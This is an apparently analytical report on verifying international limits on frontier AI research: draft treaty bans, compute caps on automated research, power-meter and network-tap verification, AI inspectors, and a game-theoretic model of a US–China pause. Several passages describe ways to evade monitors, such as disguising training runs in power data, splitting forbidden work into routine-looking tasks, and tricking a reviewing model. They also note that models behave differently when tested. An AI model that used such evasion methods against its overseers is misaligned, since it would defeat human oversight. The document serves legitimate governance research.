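Pacing may also allow faster progress than a rival can tolerate. IFP points out that "paced" research might still advance much faster than research does today. It suggests avoiding a jump as large as Claude Mythos every day, but one that size every month would still alarm most defence ministries. IFP also recommends tighter export controls, which in the best case might help extend America's lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would make caution easier for American companies.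 But Beijing would struggle to find an offer to slow down reassuring if it came with an effort to widen that lead.

IFP admits that governments can't yet verify targeted limits well. With today's tools, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

### A ban on frontier research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, would stop research that advances general-purpose AI in order to postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, perhaps for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be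 in a monitored facility.

These limits would weaken quickly if research continued. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally good model in about 20 months after one year of research, and in under seven months after two. A group of 16 chips is small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities, so no inspector would be watching. The drafters also worry about sudden breakthroughs, and cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

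The treaty would therefore restrict research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models across scattered sites or to evade the computing thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, which means allowed under monitoring. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. This duty would cover a company in one country that employed someone in a second to run experiments on chips in a third.

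Under this draft, it matters little whether a person or an AI agent did the forbidden work, because each state would have to prevent it throughout its territory. Whether research is forbidden also depends mainly on what it would achieve, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention it depends on the research's purpose. A company could not defend a more powerful training method by showing that it only wanted to sell better software.

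Accidental discoveries are harder to handle. An agent told to speed up the training of a drug-discovery model might find a method that works equally well for general-purpose AI. The draft provides for such "inadvertent discoveries" by having each state set up a secure system for reporting and containing them. But a company running thousands of agents might not notice the discovery, and an agent could already be using it in the next job. The draft does not settle whether the company or its government would then be in breach.

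The draft also assumed that governments would act before AI could do much research. To the drafters, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the field, so their plan concentrated on preventing new training, which they considered much easier to verify than the content of an existing model's reasoning. A year later, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A treaty signed now would need to monitor inference from the first day, and the drafters were unsure how difficult that would be.

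### Checking a ban

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help to verify limits on research, using the draft treaty as a framework. Five, such as teaching researchers the rules, encourage compliance but don't check it in the usual sense. The table shows how he groups the mechanisms and where each group falls short.

| Group | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | a small project may leave few traces |
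| Declared organisations | 12 | automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | undeclared organisations |
| Declared chips | 5 | review of training methods, monitoring of what agents are asked to do | hidden chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | preventing models that can do AI research from being built or spreading | late, if such models already exist |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. To encourage informants, a treaty could copy an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would set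 up an international channel for reports. An engineer could then lawfully warn a rival state through that channel, which current American law does not clearly allow.

Intelligence agencies could monitor the communications of known researchers, who would be few enough to watch. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Interviews could provide more information, and so could search warrants, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results.

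The draft's provision for inspecting suspicious sites has two weaknesses. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, which leaves little time to remove thousands of chips but plenty to delete the records on them. The coalition's executive council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, so its first two members, the United States and China, could each block inspections of their own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion but would not show what was inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives a state no right to refuse this kind of inspection, although no member has ever demanded one.

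For organizations that admit to working close to what is forbidden, Scher favors automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only whether they contained forbidden research. This would reduce the risk that Coe and Vaynman identify, because a foreign inspector could learn whether the company had broken the rules without learning how its training methods worked. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code. They would also need a reviewing model that the company's agents couldn't trick, and that neither government had trained to overlook its own side's violations.

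Inspectors could also use classifiers, which are programs that sort text by content, to monitor research agents' instructions, tool use and outputs. AI companies already use classifiers to screen their services for other forbidden uses. Scher thinks companies could screen for AI research too without much trouble, but would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that nothing had escaped the screening.

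False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose one request in 10,000 belongs to forbidden research, and a classifier catches 95% of those requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Inspectors could do better by judging whole projects, since the classifier would flag nearly all of a forbidden project's requests but only 1% of an ordinary project's. To evade this, a careful cheat would spread the work over many accounts and break it into tasks that looked like routine programming.

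The review of training runs could expose a secret laboratory because it would need a large cluster to turn its ideas into a leading model, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors would check the code for unfamiliar methods before each run on a monitored cluster. The draft treaty suggests a list of approved methods, so that any method not on it would be evidence of forbidden research. Automated tools could read the code while keeping it private. Improvements to training data would be harder to catch, because inspectors would first need a reliable way to establish which data a model had learned from.

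Regular tests of finished models could support these checks. If computing is capped and research has stopped, models should not get much better, so an unexplained gain would suggest a violation. The tests bear directly on the rate of progress, a frightened state's main concern. However, they would not cover secret models, and some models now behave differently when they recognize a test. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

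### When agents replace the experts

Automation makes some of this monitoring easier. Governments can record everything an agent reads and writes without the legal and moral objections they would face for doing the same to a person. They could also require chips to run only approved models, or ban models that are good at AI research. Scher describes one version of the ban that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of research ability. Companies would probably resist this strongly, since coding is among the most valuable things their models do.

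On the other hand, agents remove the people who might talk. Suppose that each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 members, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

With ten people and a large number of agents, it falls to about 10%. People still have to build, power and guard the data centre, but a technician who replaces faulty servers may not know what the machines are computing.

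Agents also weaken the law's deterrent effect. Scher guesses, very tentatively, that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If 5% remained and agents multiplied each researcher's output twentyfold, total output would return to its earlier level, unless a shortage of hidden chips limited it.

Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. Before AI research is automated, a covert project needs both scarce experts and chips, so an intelligence agency could find it by looking for either. Afterwards it needs only the chips, which can run both the experiments and the AI agents that design them. Every check on declared chips becomes less useful as more chips go unaccounted for, and small research clusters are practically impossible to find. Scher remains uncertain how well states could verify a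 ban.

A ban would be much easier to verify if states agreed to it before any state had a model that could replace expert researchers. After that, a stolen or hidden copy could keep doing research using only a small number of chips.

### The case against a ban

The most obvious drawback is losing the benefits better AI might bring, which IFP expects could include faster economic growth and cures for diseases. The drafters accept this loss and try to limit it by protecting research on specific applications. But many applications improve because the general models behind them improve, and those models would stop improving. By banning better AI chips, the treaty would also remove one of the main reasons permitted AI services become cheaper.

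A ban might be worth these losses if the alternative were a serious chance of human extinction, which is the drafters' main reason for proposing it. A government that mainly fears falling behind might instead prefer a narrower limit that removed the danger of a sudden jump and kept most of the benefits, if it could find one it could verify.

Surveillance is another drawback, and much of it would fall on individuals. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces where personal devices are forbidden, and polygraph tests. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty's drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.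 That answer is reasonable for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade those who doubt it is coming.

Foreign access to researchers would create a security problem as well. Under the draft, the United States and China would interview specialists who had worked on restricted topics, and the specialist's home government could supervise. Each side's intelligence service would see the interviews as a chance to identify potential recruits. A state might therefore refuse them even if it had nothing to hide.

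The ban's boundaries would also be hard to draw. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase a model's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs, without giving figures for either. Researchers often can't tell in advance how much an idea will achieve, and Scher says this makes research plans hard to review. The technical body could revise its definitions to keep the treaty up to date as the field changed, but researchers would then be unsure what might later become illegal.

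Earlier restrictions on knowledge have covered much more than weapons. The United States treated cryptographic techniques as defence articles until 1996, which held back wider development by private companies. Its law on nuclear secrets makes some information secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech. An American ban on AI research could be challenged on the same grounds.

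Unclear limits would also cause disputes between governments. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether a new training method was "significantly" better, each could in good faith accuse the other of cheating, as happened with the Soviet SS-25 missile. A list of forbidden methods would be easier to apply, but it could cover only methods that somebody had already thought of, and research agents would be free to look for others.

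## A cap on computing power for automated research

A government could limit the chips that automated research uses, for example by pledging to give it no more than 20% of the country's AI computing. Agents could work on anything within that share, and the remaining chips would serve customers. This would turn IFP's loose idea of pacing into a number that a rival could ask to check, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge ideas, as they do when enforcing a ban on research.

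### How much a cap would slow research

A cap that covered both experiments and research agents would largely avoid the dispute over how far thinking can replace computing power. Suppose agents do all the thinking, and a company that has split its chips evenly between research and customers has to cut research to 20% of its chips. It keeps 40% of the chips it used for experiments and 40% of the chips it used for agents, so in Whitfill and Wu's model its research effort falls to 40% of its previous level, whatever the elasticity. Progress would fall slightly less than effort, because some of the lost work would have been duplication. With the illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.8, the pace falls to $0.4^{0.8}$, or about 48% of what it was.

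A cap that covered only training and experiments would be weaker if the company could make up for lost experiments by running more agents. As long as people do much of the thinking, a limit on chips also leaves that part of the research unrestricted.

The cap's effect would wear off as algorithms improved. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, then after ten months the company could run as many agents on its smaller share of computing power as it ran before the cap. If they became ten times as efficient each year, this would take five months. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to hold research back. They would also do better to cap the number of chips used for research than the share, since a state could double the research allowed under a fixed share by doubling its data centres.

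*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes shares of computing power that change when AI reaches an observable capability milestone, so that neither side gives anything up before then. It also points to a reason companies might cheat. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its stock-market filing and reports that demand for computing has exceeded its capacity. The company apparently values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers.

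### Which uses would count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides a developer's computing into training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Companies probably already track these uses closely for budgeting, and the main difficulty would be agreeing on the categories. The table shows the distinctions that matter most for a cap.

| Use | Counts towards the cap? | Power readings |
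|---|---|---|
| Full-scale training | yes, if the run builds a successor | regular rhythm for weeks |
| Experiments | yes | often the same rhythm, for a shorter time on fewer chips |
| Inference by research agents | yes | irregular |
| Inference for customers | no | irregular |

Inference for research agents is the same kind of computation as inference for customers. The requests differ in who sent them and what they are for. A server also handles many requests together, adding or dropping some at every step, so one chip may be working for a customer and a research agent at the same moment. No meter could divide that chip's electricity between them.

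The simplest rule would count all inference for the company's own staff and agents as research, and no other inference. This would misclassify some uses, because the company's accountants also use its models and an outside customer may be using them to develop AI. A company could also evade the cap by arranging for a friendly customer to do its research.

Counting by content would require a classifier to read the requests. Classifiers are better suited to a cap than to a ban, where forbidden requests may be so rare that false alarms outnumber them. Suppose a fifth of all inference is AI research, and the classifier catches 95% of it and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would put the share at

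$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 19.8\%,$$

which is almost exactly right. However, much AI research looks like ordinary programming. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of customers' requests, it would report 27%, and an honest company would appear to be in breach. If a company disguised its agents' work so well that the classifier recognised only half of it, the company could devote 38% of its inference to research and still measure just under 20%.

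Counting by model might avoid some of this reading. An unreleased model has no customers, so all inference on it is internal and could count towards the cap. Under such a rule, every chip that ran one of Anthropic's three unreleased models in 2026 would have counted. But agents can also do research with released models, and a company could offer its best research model to a handful of customers to change its category. Governments could instead exempt only models that are poor at AI research. Scher considers several ways to produce such models, including filtering their training data and removing skills afterwards, and finds serious robustness problems with all of them.

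Even the line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from them, which means much of the training is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary and finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference.

Governments might want to exempt safety research from the cap, but they would then have to police that category too. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but it based this on best-effort labels for a single week. Even correctly labeled safety research can make models more capable.

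### What a power meter can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, sets out most of the technical options. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's declared work took place, that it obeyed the rule, that known chips did nothing else, and that no hidden clusters existed. The methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, so they might miss a small research cluster.

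Power meters are attractive because they can sit outside the chips, beyond the operator's control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a repeating pattern in power use. Each training step takes about a second, during which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The timing varies because every step waits for the slowest chip, so the detection software has to track it. In simulations where the meter took at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

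Kimpson and his co-authors also simulated eight ways to disguise training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments with real training, training with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

Nobody has yet repeated the test in a working data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured real hardware, but only one chip. Its power probe could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98.2% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

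These methods could support a cap on training and on many experiments, but they can't identify research agents, because their inference is no more periodic than customers' inference.

A meter might still limit how much hidden work of any kind was possible, since every operation takes energy. Inspectors would add up the declared jobs and ask whether they explained all the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's A100 chip. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the numerical precision of the arithmetic, so the same electricity bill could cover very different amounts of work. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic than the declared work.)

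The limit fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work. Under a 20% cap, hidden work on that scale could still raise research computing by about 30%. Power readings are therefore useful for checking other evidence, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

### Taps, certificates and re-runs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. For each piece of data, the gateway computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data itself. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the company has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. It can't substitute more innocent data, because the hash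 wouldn't match.

Taps could help show whether chips are serving customers or running agents internally, which power meters can't. A chip that serves customers sends its answers out of the building, so a data centre with a heavy inference load and few outgoing answers would look suspicious. A company could disguise this by sending its agents' output through the gateway too, but inspectors might then find it in their sample. The gateway is meant to make the results of hidden work hard to take out of the building, and would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper describes only a design.

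A chip could also certify its own work. A feature called secure boot lets it start only with approved system software. That software would record which model, code and inputs produced each output, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. This is the most direct way to show which model was running. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version already exists as open-source software, but they doubt the security features in current chips would withstand a determined state. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Beijing would also have to trust certificates from chips that American companies designed.

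Re-running a job requires less trust in the company's chips. Inspectors pick a record at random, run the same input through the same model on a secure cluster that both sides have checked, and compare the outputs. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always carry out the same calculation in the same order. *DiFR* (2025) presents a test that allows for these differences. With ordinary inference software, the test can reliably detect a wrongly configured model from a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

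A successful re-run shows that the model produced the recorded output, but not that the company labelled the work correctly. A company might label an accurate record of an agent's work on a better training method as "customer service". Someone would have to read the record to detect this, and a foreign inspector who read it would learn the method.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector, like the automated code reviewer that Scher favors, could read the record inside the secure cluster and report only "research" or "not research". Sixty of these verdicts carry at most 60 bits of information, about as much as eight typed characters, so they could hardly reveal a training method.

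The tests are harder to agree on. A company that saw them in advance could prepare its records to pass. If it couldn't see them, it would worry about what else they checked, although it could limit how much information left the cluster. The inspector would also have to be hard to trick.

A stricter version of the same idea in cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines how far such proofs can apply to the work of AI systems. They require a precise claim, such as "this model produced this output", and "this work is not AI research" would be much harder to define.

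The table summarises how far each method had come by late 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | training and many experiments | simulations and tests on single chips |
| Network tap | whether records match the data that passed through | designs and a small pilot |
| Chip certificate | which model ran, and on what input | limited versions, probably insecure against a state |
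| Re-running | whether a recorded job took place as claimed | working software and a small pilot |
| AI inspector | whether recorded work is research | proposed, and possibly easy to trick |

The pilots are still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a paper by the hardware company Amodo, says the company is combining network taps with the *DiFR* test on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove, for example, that a company's internal research runs on a specific model that has passed agreed tests. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the methods, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This is the developers' own account, but a sceptical government would need to see this kind of hostile testing with published failures.

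Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides had verified. These estimates rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress. Even so, a programme that started in 2026 might finish several years after the date when some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

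### Sixty random checks

Suppose these tools worked. A company has used up its 20% quota, and another 5% of its recorded work, which it has labelled as customer service, is also research. Each random check then has a 5% chance of landing on a false label, and the chance that 60 checks all miss is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

or about 4.6%. As when inspectors sample chips, the size of the total doesn't matter. Smaller violations take more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding false records that made up 0.1% of the total.

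This calculation assumes that the records are complete and that the AI inspector recognises all the research it reads. If it recognised only half, 60 checks would miss the violation 22% of the time, and inspectors would need about 120 checks to bring that below 5%. They would also have to choose records in proportion to the computing used. Otherwise a company could put its research into a few very large jobs, which a random draw from the list would seldom pick.

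Checks can also produce false alarms. If the inspector wrongly classified 1% of innocent jobs as research, an honest company would have a 45% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 60 checks. A single positive result should therefore lead to more checks before anyone alleges a breach.

Random checks reveal nothing about undeclared chips, and a cap makes such chips more valuable. In the chip-counting example, 100,000 hidden chips added only a tenth to the one million chips state B declared. Under a 20% cap, B may use 200,000 chips for research, so using the hidden chips for research as well would increase its research computing by half.

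### How quickly a state could reverse a cap

A cap on computing power for research leaves the remaining chips in place, and a government could order companies to return them to research. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models data centres in which customers' requests and training jobs share the same chips, with training using whatever capacity customers leave free. Changing the priorities in the scheduling software could put training first. Nobody appears to have published how long a complete switch would take. Research agents could probably start using the chips within hours if the right model was already running on them, but a large training run would need more preparation and suitable connections between the chips.

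Suppose A still has twice as many chips as B, both have fully automated their research under a 20% cap, and both triple their algorithmic efficiency each year. If B then gave all its chips to research, that research would run five times as fast, and B would catch up with A in about eight weeks. If A noticed after two weeks and did the same, B's efficiency would have risen only about 18% relative to A's. If A had to wait three months for the next report, B's efficiency would have tripled relative to A's, and B would already be ahead.

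However, a switch this large would cut off all of B's customers, and A would learn of it from the news. Minor cheating would be harder to notice but would achieve much less. An extra 5% of all chips would raise B's research computing by a quarter, and on the same assumptions B would need about two and a half years to catch up. (Better agents would speed up later research, so the real time would be shorter.)

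Moderate cheating is the bigger danger. B could double its research computing by taking a quarter of the chips that serve customers, and would catch up with A in under eight months. If inference costs kept falling at recent rates, they could make up for the customers' loss in about two months, so a gradual shift might cause no visible shortage. But a fifth of B's recorded work would be falsely labeled, and 60 reliable checks would almost certainly find some of it. Monthly random checks would therefore be most useful against significant violations that customers would not notice.

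### Separate data centres for customers

A government could make reversal slower by placing the chips for customers in separate buildings. Foreign inspectors would check that those buildings ran released models and served real customers. In the research buildings, they would only need to count the chips, so they would not see unreleased models or new training methods. This would protect a state's secrets much better than inspecting every job.

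Several proposals would make such buildings unsuitable for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests limiting how fast data can move between chips. Scher and Thiergart would group chips into small pods with slow outside connections, because training one model across many pods means moving large amounts of data between them. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and lists the development of chips that can't train models efficiently.

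Slow connections between sites are becoming less of an obstacle to large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites work by DeepMind on spreading these runs across sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. A pod large enough to serve a leading model might also be large enough for useful experiments, since about half the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s.

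More importantly, research agents don't need to train anything inside the customer building. They could run there, write code and send it to a research site for testing. Inspectors would still have to examine a sample of the requests, or at least confirm that the customers were real and independent of the developer.

Separation would also cost companies money, because they could no longer run training jobs on customer chips when demand is low. But if the chips in the customer buildings were physically unable to train models, a government that wanted to break the cap would have to replace them or build more research sites, which could take months and might be visible to satellites. It could still use the existing chips to run research agents immediately, but those agents could test their ideas only on the permitted research chips. B's gain would again depend on how far thinking can replace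 experiments.

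## A verified pause between a leader and a follower

A cap on research computing slows AI research without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI development together and then stop improving AI for five years. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and tells a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

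### What Plan A would do

In the story, the governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power and opens its research to the other. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly training military AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

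Between 2029 and 2035, the two countries would keep improving AI under a shared capability ceiling, which both would raise at the same rate. The pause would be temporary because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer pause would also help hidden projects, which would have more time and need fewer chips.

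The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how the governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. The plan also leaves open how long each government could safely trust the pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) built a model to answer that question.

### How a follower catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at $F$ and the follower at $F_B$, the follower advances at the rate

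$$\dot{F}_B = a_B e^{\gamma_B t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta \max(F - F_B,\, 0).$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed $a_B$ and accelerates as the country adds chips (the factor $e^{\gamma_B t}$) and as better models make research more productive (the ratio of $\phi$ values). The second term is diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month and stops once the follower has caught up.

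Gan chose the numbers so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. With those numbers, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks. Diffusion contributes half as much when half the gap is left. The follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research, which is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's would be at the same level.

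If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed $a$, it would close a gap $G$ in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. In Gan's full model the speed is not constant, because the follower keeps acquiring chips.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and keep buying chips. Gan assumes that each country's chip stock doubles every six months, and that four times the chips make research twice as fast. After two years of pause, the follower has 16 times as many chips, and its own research could run four times as fast as at the start. The capability gap has not changed, but a follower that began to cheat at that point would close it in less than half the time.

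| Follower starts cheating after | Time to catch the halted leader | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 months | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 months | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 months | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 months | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

Gan measures the response window from the start of the cheating, as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its research. Each month before detection therefore leaves the leader less time to respond. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be quick enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later. A government that watched only the capability gap would see no change over that year and might think itself as safe as ever.

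### What both governments would pay for

Gan then asks whether the two governments would keep the agreement voluntarily. In his main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race.

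Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. Their chance of catching it within a window of $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$, and cheating doesn't pay if

$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" when some level of monitoring deters cheating within that limit, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

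Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation can be sustained to month 31.8 of the planned 36. By then, the scheduled restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. If the cost doubles, cooperation can't be sustained at any point. A promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified along with the pause, extends the period to month 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and so gives each government more to lose by breaking it.

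But a supportable agreement might not be a reassuring one. The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching its rival in time would need six times as much monitoring. Even on the first day of the pause, this is more than three times what either country would pay for in Gan's example.

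### Rivals of similar strength

The window is shorter when the two countries are more alike. If the follower has as many chips as the leader and gets no help from diffusion, but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the agreement could not begin at Gan's standard cost. It could begin at half that cost, because the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months.

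Plan A would probably narrow the gap in AI capability between the two countries. Both would work under the same ceiling for six years, with AI that is available to everyone, and Alexander thinks China would accept partly because an enforced tie would suit the side that is behind. By 2035 their best models might be equally capable, and a country that cheated would take the lead at once. Whether cooperation is supportable would then depend on how large a lead is decisive. It is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, but never if six months' worth is enough.

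Neither result gives an end date for Plan A. Gan's pause lasts three years and begins when AI can automate engineering, while Plan A's lasts five years and begins when AI reaches the level of top experts. In Gan's model, research at that level runs ten times as fast on the same chips, so there is little reason to expect a longer window.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The other inputs also matter a great deal.

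| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of the control at stake in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 45% | 25.7 |
| Leader's secret advance also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |

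The last row relaxes the assumption in Gan's main example that the leader would always need 12 months to cheat successfully. Gan calculates this time for the follower, but the leader's chips accumulate too. If the leader's advance became decisive once it had made 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the follower would be the first to lose confidence in the pause.

The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 that its authors put together in "the better part of a week" and describe as less thought-through than *AI 2040*. The 81% share for diffusion follows from those inputs.

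Gan also assumes that the leader would restart development after catching the follower cheating. The same August post puts the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75%. In Gan's model, a race between two countries raises this to 80%, and a leader that believed this figure would rather let the follower win than rejoin the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried only a 25% risk, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement could hold only through month 0.1. A pause therefore needs governments that fear a race enough to pay for inspections but would still resume racing if the other side cheated.

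It is also unclear whether being overtaken would be decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start passes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if it waits for the scheduled restart. The response window matters if a temporary lead is itself useful, for instance for a cyberattack. Plan A also includes a harsher response than restarting research, a threat against the chips themselves, which Buteau discusses as "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Gan's game leaves out this threat, which might deter cheating even after the leader had lost its lead, but could turn a dispute over an inspection into an armed conflict.

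Gan's model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If those secrets were worth as much to each country as the inspections cost, including them would be equivalent to doubling the cost of monitoring, and there would be no agreement. Gan also assumes that findings are public and always true. Real inspectors would raise some false alarms, any of which could restart the race.

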